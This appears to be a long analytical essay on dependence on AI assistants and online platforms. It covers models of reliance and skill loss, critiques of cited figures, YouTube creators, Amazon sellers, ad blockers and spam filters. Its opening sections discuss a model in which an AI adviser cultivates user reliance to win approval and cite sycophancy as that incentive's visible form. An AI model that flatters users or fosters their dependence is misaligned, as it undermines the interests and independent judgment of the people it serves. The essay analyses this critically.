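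According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), AI users who switch already stand to lose their setup and credentials for the Model Context Protocol, the standard by which AI agents connect to outside tools, as well as an assistant's memory of them. The paper cites an estimate that moving more use to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy. It treats users' failure to move as a sign of what they will pay for reliability and to avoid the trouble of moving. According to the paper, people would still switch if the gap in price and performance became large enough.

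AI agents may also make switching easier. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), they could carry out an entire migration, so lock-in would remain mainly where a provider holds a history that nobody can export or where other people refuse to move. An agent might well transfer the tuner's client list in an afternoon, but it couldn't restore her habit of checking drafts, and she might not check the new assistant's drafts either. Easier switching therefore protects her better against a price rise than against the loss in Oberman's model.

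### How well the assumptions hold up

The whole argument depends on the link between reliance and approval. If α is zero, the adviser never cultivates reliance, however patient it is. Oberman assumes the link and cites sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as the visible form of the incentive. Sycophancy suggests that flattery earns approval, but it doesn't show that people rate the same answer higher once they rely on the assistant. Researchers could test that by having the same people rate comparable answers before and after months of use.

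The outcome also depends on whose patience counts. An assistant trained only on ratings of single replies has patience close to zero and would just answer. But a company that keeps whichever version has the most active users after six months is patient, even if nobody trained the assistant to be.

Gaining influence is also different from abusing it. In the hard-task example, the plain answer and the cultivating message both push the person towards the easy task. But Oberman also gives the adviser a message that recommends the hard task and earns exactly as much approval as the plain answer. An adviser that pursues only approval therefore has a reason to gain influence but, once it has finished cultivating, no reason to use it against the person. The 47 percent is what a hostile adviser could take, so people who think only actual interference counts as domination won't see it as a harm in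 itself.

Good answers don't increase reliance in this model, which is odd, since the driver in his example stopped checking the directions because they were usually right. He calls ignoring the quality of advice a deliberate worst-case assumption, but it could make the problem look too easy to someone choosing safeguards. If accurate answers make people stop checking, reliance will grow even when the adviser gains nothing from cultivating it, and shortening sessions to remove that incentive won't keep reliance low.

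A single number for reliance also hides differences between tasks. The tuner may follow her assistant's advice on scheduling 90 percent of the time and its advice on prices 10 percent of the time. The average of 50 percent is little help in estimating how much money she could lose. People also tend to check more carefully when the stakes are high, but in the model they are as likely to obey a ruinous message as a trivial one, and they cannot decide to rely on the adviser less.

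The person in the model can't learn anything from the advice either. A real driver told to leave the motorway might guess that there is a traffic jam and pick a different detour. Oberman acknowledges that someone who uses advice this way can guarantee themselves at least as much as the person in the model, so his results may overstate their loss. It is an open question whether their guarantee still falls steadily as reliance rises.

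**Loss of skill.** Oberman keeps the person's unaided ability fixed, and he says that neither a cap nor a reset would deal with its decline. Huang and Vishnoi model that decline directly. They track skill θ (theta) and the share of tasks delegated, p, both between 0 and 1:

change in θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Δ sets how fast disuse erodes skill, κ (kappa) sets how fast habits of delegation change, and θₐ is the AI's skill. In the first equation, skill grows with practice and shrinks with delegation. In the second, people delegate more whenever the AI's error, measured as the squared distance from perfect skill, is smaller than their own.

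Nearly every user in this model ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and total delegation. At the default settings, the AI's skill is 0.5 and Δ is 2. A user as skilled as the AI then keeps learning if she starts by delegating less than a third of her tasks, and loses her skill if she starts by delegating more. If the AI's skill is 0.9, the threshold for a user who matches it is only about 5 percent.

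No one in the model wants her to become dependent, yet an AI built purely to help can have the same long-run effect as Oberman's cultivating adviser. Removing bad incentives therefore isn't enough to prevent dependence. The model is meant to describe general patterns and hasn't been calibrated to human behaviour, so its extreme endpoints shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

**Other people.** Oberman's guarantees cover one relationship at a time. As he points out, the people who would enforce a cap are users of AI themselves. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, add peer pressure to a model of skill and delegation. Their equation for delegation D is

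change in D = D(1 − D) × [γ(K − H) + δD̄]

where K is the AI's capability, H is the person's, and D̄ is the average delegation among everyone else. Here γ measures how strongly people respond to a difference in capability and δ measures peer pressure. Take someone with a capability of 1.0, an AI at 0.8, a γ of 1 and a δ of 0.5. On merit alone she would delegate less over time. Once others delegate more than 40 percent of their work, she delegates more anyway.

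In simulations of the model, human capability collapses when the AI's capability reaches about 85% of an expert's. I would not rely much on that number because there is little evidence for it.

The paper estimates forgetting rates in four fields from one data point each. It acknowledges that such fits have zero degrees of freedom, so the data could not have contradicted the model. It also reports that the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but that compares a rate per study session with a rate per month. Its larger test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet adoption standing in for delegation, so it can't isolate the effect of AI. The model also assumes that people who have lost nearly all of a skill relearn it extremely slowly, although old skills usually come back quickly.

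### The same idea applied to institutions

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, moves from individuals to governments. C is an institution's capacity to contest and change what its AI systems recommend, and D is the share of decisions it makes without human deliberation. Each year,

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − α if the capacity went unused)

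Sahoo sets δ, the yearly loss of capacity from delegation, at 8 percent and α, the yearly loss from disuse, at 9 percent. An institution that delegates everything and never deliberates would lose 17 percent of its capacity a year, and half of it in under four years. Delegation also rises as capacity falls. Sahoo concludes that institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With the lowest rates tried, this takes 40 to 50 years, and with the highest, 8 to 12.

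In Sahoo's equation, capacity declines without anyone needing a motive and can never grow back, whereas Oberman's adviser has a reason to build reliance, and that reliance can fade. The equation leaves out hiring and training, so any lasting delegation drives capacity towards zero at whatever positive rates one enters. It allows no other endpoint, yet Sahoo presents the unchanging endpoint as a sign that the result is robust. The equation also can't produce the recovery that Sahoo reports under the strongest reforms. The paper gives no number for the point of no return, so readers can't recalculate its figure of 15 to 20 years.

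The 8 and 9 percent rates don't follow from the studies cited for them, at least in the following cases:

- Sahoo cites Argote and Miron-Spektor's *Organizational Learning* (2011) for a 5 to 15 percent loss of knowledge during outsourcing. Its abstract describes a theoretical framework for how organisations learn.
- For a 10 to 15 percent monthly loss of skill under reliance on AI, the citation is to Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their abstract describes experiments on how well people understand when an AI system makes mistakes.
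- The source for a 10 to 20 percent monthly loss of complex skills is Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown (2009), in *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. As the title suggests, they argue against decay over time as the main cause of forgetting, and their subject is short-term memory.

Even if one accepts the figures, Sahoo's arithmetic is wrong. Monthly losses of 5 to 20 percent compound to between 46 and 93 percent a year, not the 8 to 12 percent that Sahoo gives.

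Sahoo's historical test has a similar problem. Sahoo finds that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and treats this as evidence that capacity doesn't recover after a crisis. But spending isn't the same as capacity, and the fall had little to do with delegating decisions to AI. Sahoo also says that the $150 billion was about 86 percent of all federal spending, which would put the entire budget at about $175 billion, when it was actually trillions of dollars.

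Institutions may still forget. The best-known evidence comes from American shipyards in the Second World War, but estimates based on it vary widely. In the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut reports an early estimate that knowledge decayed by 15 to 25 percent a month and a later one, credited to Peter Thompson, of 3 to 6 percent. The abstract of Thompson (2007) says the rate "may well be zero". Even 3 percent a month would come to about 31 percent a year, so Sahoo's rates fall well within the range of published estimates, but so do much higher and much lower rates.

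There may be no single rate of skill loss. The review *Surgery and technical skill decay* finds no precise timeframe for the loss of surgical skills, partly because the timeframe depends on how complex the task is. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76 percent of their gain in speed after a year but only 60 percent of their gain in rated quality.

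Institutions can also lose knowledge when people leave, which calls for a different remedy from lost practice. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) separates the two in data on ambulance companies and finds a sizable loss of skill. By contrast, the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* reports that costs at two aircraft makers rose only slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had kept working and filled in on the production line. A benefits office that gives its casework to AI but keeps its experienced supervisors working on some of the cases might therefore lose much less knowledge than one that lets them go.

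## How creators and marketplace sellers came to depend on platforms

Models of reliance mostly use assumed rates. Online platforms provide evidence from actual behavior, because people have been accepting attractive offers from them for nearly twenty years. A platform's ranking software stands between a video maker and her viewers, or between a seller and his shoppers, though it doesn't send emails or buy things for anyone, as an AI agent would.

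People who regularly make videos or posts for such platforms, often for money, call themselves creators. Influencers are creators who earn money from companies that want to reach their followers.

### Five offers, each worth accepting

MediaWell's *Like & Subscribe* (2026), a review of research on influencers, traces influencing back to the fashion bloggers of the 2000s. A blogger with her own website could choose its layout, sell its advertising space and keep its address if she changed hosting companies. Instagram rose in the early 2010s, and TikTok took off during the lockdowns of 2020. Instagram and YouTube then quickly added their own short-video formats, so creators who had learned to make polished photographs or long videos came under pressure to learn another format.

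On YouTube, the separate offers are easy to see. They overlapped in time, and many creators accepted only some of them.

| Offer | What creators gained | Decision that moved to the platform | What leaving then cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hosting and an audience | Worldwide publication without a broadcaster's approval | Which content and formats are allowed | Subscribers, comments and links to old videos |
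| A share of advertising revenue | Income without having to find advertisers | The split, and who is eligible | That income |
| Recommendation to strangers | Viewers who had never heard of them | Reach | The supply of new viewers |
| Analytics | Knowledge of what viewers watch and abandon | Which measure of success to aim for, and so indirectly format | Know-how that fits one ranking system |
| Brand deals | Often their largest source of income | How to count the audience that sponsors pay for | Sponsors who want reach on that platform |

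YouTube has shared advertising revenue with some creators since 2008 (Hua, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022, *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube*). They now get 55 percent for long videos and 45 percent for Shorts, YouTube's short format. YouTube can also influence content by deciding which topics can earn advertising money. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, lists firearms and "controversial issues" among the topics that could not.

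The same essay says that YouTube's recommendation system chooses 70 percent of what people watch. Recommendations may have been the most generous offer to a beginner, since strangers would see her work without her having to find them.

Creators still depend on platforms for brand deals, even though the sponsor pays them directly. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) cites forecasts that put sponsored content at 59 percent of US creators' revenue in 2026, against 24.4 percent from platform payouts. Sponsors want to know how many people watch, and YouTube defines what counts as a view of its videos. According to RedShark News' *YouTube changes unsettle creators as now it changes how views are counted*, YouTube has counted a view from a video's first frame since August 2026, with no minimum watch time. Public view counts will therefore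 jump without anybody watching more, although YouTube calculates its own payments separately.

### Why followers stay behind

A YouTube creator with 200,000 subscribers can see how many she has, but she has no list of their names. She can ask viewers in a video to follow her to another site, but YouTube largely determines how many of them see that video.

Creators have little control over their relationship with subscribers, as a change to children's videos on YouTube showed in January 2020. After settling a children's privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), YouTube limited personalised features on videos made for children. The journal version of *COPPAcalypse?*, a study of the settlement, reports that these features included notifications to subscribers. Creators of children's videos could no longer use notifications to reach subscribers who had asked to hear about new videos.

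TikTok loosens the tie further. It shows each new video to a small group of people and then to more if they respond well, so an unknown creator can reach millions and a famous one can flop. According to the Knight essay, this may open large audiences to more people but also make creators easier to replace, since someone else will always have an engaging video ready.

When a platform's ranking determines how many people see their work, creators start tailoring it to the ranking. YouTube's "reply girls" found that suggestive thumbnails drew clicks, which led the software to recommend their videos more widely. After YouTube changed its ranking in 2012, some creators shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes of viewing. YouTube told them that neither approach would necessarily work and that they should make videos people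 wanted to watch.

### From clicks to watch time

In early 2011, YouTube's recommendation team was trying to maximise views. Its engineering director, Cristos Goodrow, describes the result in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. If they gave up and tried three more videos, YouTube counted four views and treated this as a success.

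On 15 March 2012, YouTube began recommending videos according to how long they kept people watching. Daily views immediately fell by about 20 percent, but as many people visited the site as before, and they watched for longer. By May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. YouTube later extended the change to search results.

People give two explanations for the switch from clicks to watch time. One is that clicks rewarded misleading titles and pictures, while watch time better reflected whether people liked what they found. The other is that people who stay longer see more advertisements. Goodrow gave both reasons, and both can be true, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) point out in *Agentic AI*, a study of earlier tools that promised to act for users.

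I find the first explanation convincing, since almost nobody wants the man in the living room, but a measure can be better than clicks and still be a poor guide to what people value. Gamba and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that people keep watching and later regret. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was working on a new measure called "quality watch time", so the company apparently saw room for improvement too.

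YouTube's power to change the ranking mattered more to creators than its reasons for doing so. Goodrow remembers a call from a man who had quit his job to make videos and now feared he couldn't pay his mortgage. Goodrow says the videos were misleading, so the change was probably right for viewers. But it took away much of the man's income, and he learned of the change from his falling numbers.

### What later rule changes cost

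In 2017, big brands boycotted YouTube because their advertisements were appearing next to hateful videos. YouTube responded by helping advertisers avoid anything that might seem controversial. Ethan and Hila Klein, who ran the popular comedy channel h3h3Productions, said the change was destroying their livelihood. The Knight essay describes how they moved towards podcasts and video diaries, which were easier to make money from.

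In January 2018, YouTube raised the threshold for earning money from 10,000 lifetime views to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year (YouTube, 2018). Existing channels had about a month before the new rule applied to them too. Of the channels affected, 99 percent had earned less than $100 in the previous year, so most people lost little income. The change is therefore better evidence that YouTube decides who can earn money than that creators suffered hardship.

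The 2020 change to children's videos did more measurable damage. In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared children's channels with others among 5,066 leading American channels, before and after the change. Views of the children's channels fell by 20 percent. Their creators produced 13 percent less and turned towards other audiences, and the proportion of original content fell by 11 percent. Viewing also became more concentrated among the top channels. These figures don't include income, which would have fallen by more than views if each view also earned less without personalised advertising.

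A privacy regulator caused that shock, so even a platform that put its creators first might have had to pass it on to them. Creators who depend on one intermediary are exposed to its legal troubles as well as its ambitions.

Sometimes creators can't tell what has changed. In August 2025, many saw their view counts drop, and PPC Land reported that one channel owner put the fall at roughly 30 percent for his channel and others. Jeff Geerling, who has posted on YouTube since 2006, wrote *YouTube views are down (don't panic)* (Geerling, 2025) after four unusually weak videos in a row. In mid-September, about a month after the drop began, he added that YouTube had confirmed a connection with viewers who use ad blockers. These viewers bring in little advertising money, so the drop probably mattered most to creators who sell sponsorships based on their view counts.

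YouTube announced its next change in August 2026. From 1 February 2027, new applicants will need 8,000 hours of viewing, double the old number, or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days. RedShark News cites an estimate that about 85,000 channels (range 50,000 to 125,000) fall between the old and new thresholds. Creators already in the programme will keep their place, which is gentler than in 2018, but they too will earn nothing from Shorts whenever their Shorts views over the previous 90 days are below 10 million.

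All YouTube partners have until 31 January to accept the new terms, according to The Next Web's *YouTube just doubled the price of admission to its Partner Program*. They can refuse, just as the piano tuner can cancel her assistant, but some who are still on an older contract will lose their income from fan payments if they don't sign a newer one.

### What economists' models add

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, describe creators' competition as an "exposure game". Viewers have a fixed amount of attention, and each creator makes whatever will capture the most of it. The chance that a viewer sees a given video is

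p = exp(s/τ) / sum of exp(s′/τ) over all competing videos

where s is the software's estimate of how well the video suits that viewer, s′ is the same estimate for each video in the competition, and τ (tau) sets how widely the platform spreads attention. Suppose two videos score 0.9 and 0.6. If τ is 0.1, the better match gets about 95 percent of the exposure. If τ is 1, it gets only 57 percent.

Creators can't see τ, which sets how widely the platform spreads attention, but it affects which videos are worth making. Hron and colleagues find that spreading attention widely encourages videos with broad appeal, while concentrating it encourages creators to specialise. They also prove that there may be no stable outcome in which every creator settles on one kind of video. Each new video can give another creator a reason to change theirs, so creators may keep adapting even if the platform never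 changes its ranking.

The creators in this model know exactly how the ranking works, but real creators have to guess at it by trial and error. The model also leaves out viewers who arrive from an outside link, so it fits creators who depend entirely on recommendations better than those with a mailing list.

Chen and colleagues turn to the platform's side of the bargain and treat attention as a kind of wage. The quality of a video is the creator's ability multiplied by effort, and the creator's payoff is

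u(X) − e

where X is the attention received, u(X) is what that attention is worth to the creator, through sponsorships or simply the pleasure of having an audience, and e is effort. In the simplest version, the platform knows everyone's ability. It then asks for more and more effort until e equals u(X), which leaves creators no better off than if they had stayed away. Their outside option, set to zero in the model, is all that limits how hard the platform can push. When the platform can't observe ability, talented creators keep some of the gain, because they can reach the required quality with less effort than it expects.

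A platform may even have reason to show people videos they don't want. Suppose a creator of cooking videos has an ability of 2, and attention from X thousand people is worth √X to her. With 9,000 interested viewers, she puts in 3 units of effort and produces a quality of 6. If the platform also shows her videos to 7,000 people who dislike cooking, the attention is worth 4 and the quality rises to 8. If each fan values a unit of quality at 1 and every viewer loses 1 by watching, the fans gain 18,000 in total from the higher quality and the others lose 7,000. The platform can then collect the difference of 11,000 by showing more advertisements.

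The platform's best policy creates an "attention cliff", where creators below a certain ability get no attention and those just above it get a substantial amount. If the platform can also pay money, under a mild condition it pays only the most able creators and rewards everyone else with exposure alone. This resembles YouTube's eligibility bar for payment, although YouTube measures viewing hours rather than ability.

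The model has a single platform and a fixed outside option. It can explain why creators with poor alternatives get poor terms, but not how their alternatives became poor.

### Sellers on Amazon

Amazon's independent sellers also accepted several offers from the company: access to its shoppers, then storage and delivery of their goods, and then paid advertising. In the main public account of what followed, the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), the agency and 17 states accuse Amazon of maintaining illegal monopolies. The complaint's figures are one side's allegations, as the trial is due to begin on 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025).

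According to the complaint, Amazon took an average of 27.6 percent of sales from sellers who used its delivery service in 2014, and nearly half by 2022. Delivery fees rose about 30 percent between 2020 and 2022. One seller said, "We have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it." In a 2021 survey, fewer than 10 percent of sellers were satisfied with their costs and profits on Amazon.

Sellers also pay for ranking. Their basic fees were once enough to get them a prominent place in search results. The FTC says they now have to buy advertising, because shoppers are 46 times more likely to click on an advertised product than on an unadvertised one. That number surely overstates the effect of advertising, since sellers tend to advertise the products they expect to sell. Still, Retail Dive puts Amazon's advertising revenue at nearly $70 billion in 2025.

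The FTC's most serious claim about control is that Amazon penalizes sellers who charge less on other sites. According to the complaint, Amazon searches the internet for these lower prices and removes the sellers' offers from the "Buy Box", the panel with the purchase buttons through which nearly 98 percent of Amazon's sales pass. It may also bury their products in the search results. Sellers who charge less on their own websites may therefore have to raise their prices there. The FTC also alleges that Amazon reserves its Prime label largely for sellers who use its delivery service, which makes it more expensive to sell through several marketplaces at once.

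Amazon disputes this, saying that delivery and advertising are optional and that its delivery fees average 30 percent less than other large providers' standard shipping. Reason Foundation's *The FTC’s case against Amazon is built on bad economics* argues that fees rose only where Amazon added services. This is a fair objection to many comparisons of seller fees, because a seller who switches from a warehouse to Amazon will pay Amazon more without being worse off. It is weaker against the FTC's figures, which cover sellers who used Amazon's delivery service at both dates. More spending on advertising could explain part of the rise, but whether sellers can do without advertising is disputed.

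A second lawsuit concerns how Amazon prices those advertisements. Sellers bid for each click, and Amazon told them for years that the winner would pay about a cent more than the next bidder. Morton's *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges* quotes training materials in which sellers bid 75, 60 and 45 cents and the winner pays about 61. From 2019, Amazon also applied its own estimate of what the ad space was worth. In the same example, the winner would pay 70 cents if Amazon's estimate was 70, and her full bid of 75 if the estimate was 80.

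The FTC and 22 states sued over this in August 2026. They allege that winners in the main type of auction paid their full bid 30 to 40 percent of the time in 2021 and about 80 percent in 2024. Advertisers could see only average prices, Morton reports, and an employee noted that advertisers would blame competitors for the increase.

Amazon answers that no advertiser paid more than its bid, that the average price of a click stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024, and that clicks now lead to sales more often. It also says that the average winning bid fell by half over the same years. If bids halved while prices held steady, advertisers now pay a larger share of what they bid, which fits the FTC's description of the mechanism. They may not be worse off, though, because clicks that lead to sales more often are worth more.

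### Audiences they never had before

Many creators would have had no audience without YouTube. RedShark News reports that YouTube has paid creators more than $100 billion in four years and has over 3 million of them in its programme. In 2017, despite boycotts and complaints, the number of channels earning at least $100,000 rose by more than 40 percent.

Most creators earn little from advertising. According to the Knight essay, written around 2021, the top 3 percent of creators received 90 percent of views, and the average creator in that group made $16,800 a year from advertising. This doesn't show that the platform mistreated the rest, because, as the essay notes, very unequal rewards are normal in such markets, and most musicians and actors struggled long before YouTube. MediaWell uses the media scholar Brooke Duffy's term "aspirational labor" for the unpaid work people do in the hope of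 success that will probably never come.

Creators have also built incomes that YouTube doesn't control. Hua and colleagues searched 71 million videos from about 136,000 channels, all with at least 10,000 subscribers, for links to donation pages, merchandise and shops that pay a commission. They found such links on 61 percent of the channels. In 2018, about 20 percent of channels linked to a donation service, up from 2.7 percent in 2008. Channels posted 43 percent more in the year after they started using these links, but Hua and colleagues don't claim that the extra income caused the increase. Channels may look for more income when they are already expanding.

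Outside income can weaken a platform's hold on creators, which some people will not welcome because it makes the platform's rules harder to enforce. Hua and colleagues found links to outside funding especially common on far-right and anti-feminist channels, which risk losing their advertising money for breaking YouTube's rules. Losing that money has little effect on a channel whose viewers pay it directly.

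But most of these links sit beneath YouTube videos, so they do much less for a creator whose videos stop reaching people than for one whose share of advertising revenue falls. Paid memberships on YouTube offer even less protection, because YouTube sets the entry requirements for those too. A membership on an outside service such as Patreon survives a dispute with YouTube, though the creator is then subject to Patreon's rules.

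A mailing list is better because the creator holds the addresses and can move them to another email company. Posting on several platforms also helps if the audiences differ. A cook with 50,000 viewers on YouTube, 30,000 on TikTok and 8,000 email addresses can survive a bad change on any one, although she has to spend time on all three. Very famous people may not need these precautions. MediaWell says Andrew Tate's audience arguably grew after YouTube banned him in 2022, because his followers reposted his videos from other accounts.

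### Control lost and control never held

Before YouTube, someone who wanted to show a comedy sketch to a million people usually needed a television executive's approval. On YouTube, she can publish almost anything but can't determine who sees it, so she has gained a weaker kind of control than a broadcaster has. She lost no control when YouTube began ranking her sketches, because she had never controlled how they reached people. I think this describes most creators better than the claim that they lost control of their work.

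However, creators' outside options can get worse after they join a platform. The man who phoned Goodrow had a job before he made videos for a living, but he had none when YouTube changed its ranking. His outside option was worse than when he started, even though YouTube had never taken away an audience he could have had without it. The same change would only have disappointed someone who posts videos at weekends and keeps her job.

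Bloggers and shopkeepers who already had their own customers had more to lose. A shop with a website could set its own prices there before it listed products on Amazon. If the FTC proves its case, all three conditions for a harmful transfer of control hold: Amazon now limits those prices, the shop can't easily afford to leave, and Amazon's interests plainly differ from the shop's. The evidence for a transfer is therefore stronger for established sellers than for creators, even though creators' complaints are more familiar.

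### Early marks of dependence

Income gave almost no warning of dependence in these cases. Makers of misleading videos were doing well until the day YouTube changed its ranking, and a seller's Amazon sales can grow while the profit on each sale shrinks. Other signs appeared earlier, but the people in these cases all became dependent, so the cases don't show how often the same signs are harmless.

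Creators depended on the platform from the first day because they could reach their own followers only through it. They then began to change what they made to suit the ranking. Within months of YouTube's 2012 ranking change, creators were already adjusting the length of their videos based on rumours.

Later, the platforms made their terms worse, and few people left. This is an ambiguous sign of dependence, because people also accept higher fees when a service has improved. It is more worrying when they have to pay for something that used to be included, as Amazon's sellers say happened with good placement in search, and worse still when they can't find out why their results have changed. Geerling could see that his views had fallen but not that ad blockers were involved, and Amazon showed advertisers an average price without explaining how it had calculated it.

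Dependence was clearest when a platform's rules began to govern what people did off the platform. A seller who is afraid to offer a discount on his own website because of Amazon's rules depends on Amazon, even if most of his income comes from elsewhere.

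## Four earlier tools that acted for users: ad blockers, recommenders, robo-advisors and spam filters

The makers of ad blockers, recommender systems, robo-advisors and spam filters offered to act for users, which YouTube and Amazon never offered to do for creators or sellers. The history of these four tools may therefore be a closer guide to what happens with AI agents. Gamba and colleagues compare the four to find out when users keep a say in how such a tool works.

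The study is about contestation, the organised ability of affected people to challenge and change an intermediary's rules. Anyone can open their spam folder and recover a message, but that only gives them control over their own inbox. With contestation, people whose emails keep disappearing could get the filter's rules changed.

Gamba and colleagues chose extensively studied tools whose outcomes ranged from lasting community control to none. They ask what each tool runs on, what information it can use and what it is meant to do. An ad blocker, for example, runs on a browser, uses a list of addresses that serve ads, and is meant to remove the ads that its makers or users consider unwanted. Whoever controls the browser, the list or the definition of an unwanted ad therefore limits what every ad blocker can do.

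### Ad blockers: from volunteers' lists to Google's browser

An ad blocker cancels the browser's requests to known advertising addresses and hides any ads that get through. From about 2006, many ad blockers relied on EasyList, a public list of blocking rules maintained by volunteers. Anyone could read it, argue for a change, or copy it and run their own version. But researchers later found that about 90 percent of its rules for blocking requests did nothing in ordinary browsing, and mistakes could last for months.

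In 2011 Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, began letting some ads through. Its Acceptable Ads programme allowed ads that didn't move, make noise or interrupt the text, and users had to opt out to block them. Most publishers could join for free, but the largest had to pay a share of their ad revenue, normally 30 percent, according to Fortune (2016).

Walls, Kilmer and colleagues report in *Measuring the Impact and Perception of Acceptable Advertisements* that the programme's list grew from 9 exceptions in 2011 to 5,936 by April 2015. A single update in June 2013 added 1,262 of them for Google's search ads. Anyone could look up that change in a public log, but Eyeo kept its agreements with publishers private, so users could see that Google's ads were allowed but not what Google had paid.

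Publishers sued, but Germany's highest civil court upheld both ad blocking and the paid exceptions in 2018, as CMS (2018), Eyeo's law firm, reported. In 2025 the same court sent a separate copyright claim back for a new hearing, according to heise online's *Copyright*. The developer Raymond Hill rejected paid exceptions. His ad blocker, uBlock Origin, lets users choose their own lists and write their own rules.

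The advertising industry then set its own standards. ANA, an American advertisers' association, lists Google, Facebook and several trade bodies among the founders of the Coalition for Better Ads, which published a list of unacceptable ad formats in 2017. Consumers contributed by answering surveys. The standards protect the industry as much as the reader. A lawyer for the coalition told Fortune (2017) that they mark the point at which an ad makes people more likely to use an ad blocker.

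Chrome, Google's browser, began enforcing the standards in North America and Europe in 2018 and worldwide in July 2019. It removes all ads from sites that repeatedly break them. Google's *Building a Better World Wide Web* (2019) reports that Chrome had removed ads from fewer than 1 percent of the millions of sites reviewed, and that two thirds of the publishers who once broke the standards now met them. People without an ad blocker avoided some of the worst ads without having to do anything. But Google, the largest seller of online advertising, now had wide discretion over which ads were acceptable.

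Google lets publishers contest a review, and BBB National Programs' *Coalition for Better Advertising* describes a scheme that lets participating companies challenge another company's compliance. Gamba and colleagues' claim that the coalition has no mechanism for challenging its decisions is therefore slightly too strong, though neither process lets users challenge the standards themselves.

Google's next change, announced in late 2018, affected ad blockers directly. Until then, an ad blocker in Chrome could inspect each request as it happened and cancel it or let it through. Under the new extension system, Manifest V3, the ad blocker has to give Chrome its filtering rules in advance, and Chrome limits how many it will apply. Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* shows that Chrome disabled the older extensions for all ordinary users in July 2025 and removed the last of them from its store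 on 31 August 2026. CyberInsider points out that the removal also affects people who use other browsers that still support the older extensions.

Gamba and colleagues write that Manifest V3 substantially reduced what ad blockers could do, citing a 2021 critique by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They later acknowledge that developers disagree about the size of the effect. But *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) compared old and new versions of four ad blockers on 114 websites and found no significant drop in the number of ads or trackers blocked. One of the four blocked about 30 percent more trackers. The test used default settings and display ads, so the result may not hold for video ads or for people who write their own rules.

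Google also made concessions. AdGuard, which makes an ad blocker, reported that 5 percent of its users added custom lists and that a quarter of those, or about one in 80 of all its users, needed more than the 5,000 updatable rules Chrome allowed. According to Google's *Improvements to content filtering in Manifest V3*, the company raised the limit to 30,000 for most such rules after discussions in a group of browser and extension developers. Google also let extensions run 50 lists at once, although the developers had asked for only 20. The developers would have had no formal power to overrule Google if it had refused.

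Anyone who wants the full version of uBlock Origin can still switch to Firefox, but switching doesn't change Chrome's rules for everyone else. About 65 percent of desktop users worldwide have Chrome, according to The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin*.

### Spam filters: cleaner inboxes, closed rules

The designers of email included no way to check who had sent a message. When junk mail became a serious problem in the 1990s, volunteers began publishing blocklists, databases of internet addresses that had sent spam. Any mail server could use them, and a blocked sender could read the criteria, argue in public and ask for removal. Some lists unfairly blocked whole ranges of addresses, cutting off entire regions or internet providers along with the spammers, a practice critics called digital redlining.

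From the mid-2000s, spammers sent their messages through large networks of hijacked home computers, which made it hard to keep the lists up to date. The big email companies turned to classifiers, which learn from examples to recognise spam, and trained them on their users' mail. Companies also began to coordinate email delivery standards through M3AAWG, an industry group that restricts its membership and doesn't publish its proceedings.

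*The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) describes spam detection at the largest providers as nearly perfect. But a sender whose messages are filtered out no longer learns why. Suppose a village choir runs its own mail server and its concert invitations stop reaching people on Gmail. In 2003 it could have looked itself up on a blocklist and asked to be removed. Now it has to guess what went wrong, and the people on Gmail may not notice that they haven't received an invitation.

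The old system wasn't democratic, though. Mathew and Cheshire (2017), in *Risky Business*, argue that effective network security, including work against spam, depends on trust among professionals. Most email users probably had no part in running the blocklists, so the people who lost influence were mainly server administrators and small senders.

Blocklists are still in use too. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined spam that senders routed through home internet connections. Of the failed deliveries, 30 percent failed because of a blocklist and 69 percent because of the message's content. But some error messages mentioned the mail server's own blocklist, so we can't tell from the 30 percent how much influence the volunteers' lists still have.

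### Robo-advisors: legal duties and profitable defaults

A robo-advisor asks a customer about her finances and risk tolerance, assigns her to a risk category and invests her money in the funds chosen for that category. The first commercial services appeared in the United States between about 2008 and 2012 and gave people with small savings a cheap, diversified portfolio.

Investment advisers already had legal duties to their clients, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces in the United States. In the European Union, the MiFID II rules specify how firms must assess and document a customer's attitude to risk. Even so, audits published between 2018 and 2020 found that some of the questions firms asked had no visible effect on a customer's risk category, and that firms could give customers in the same risk category very different portfolios.

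Defaults mattered a great deal. In work by Bräuer that Gamba and colleagues cite, investors who had previously held only shares stayed at the platform's default of 50 percent. This doesn't show that the default hurt them, and the paper's title, *Nudged into Better Portfolios and Lower Risk*, suggests that it helped.

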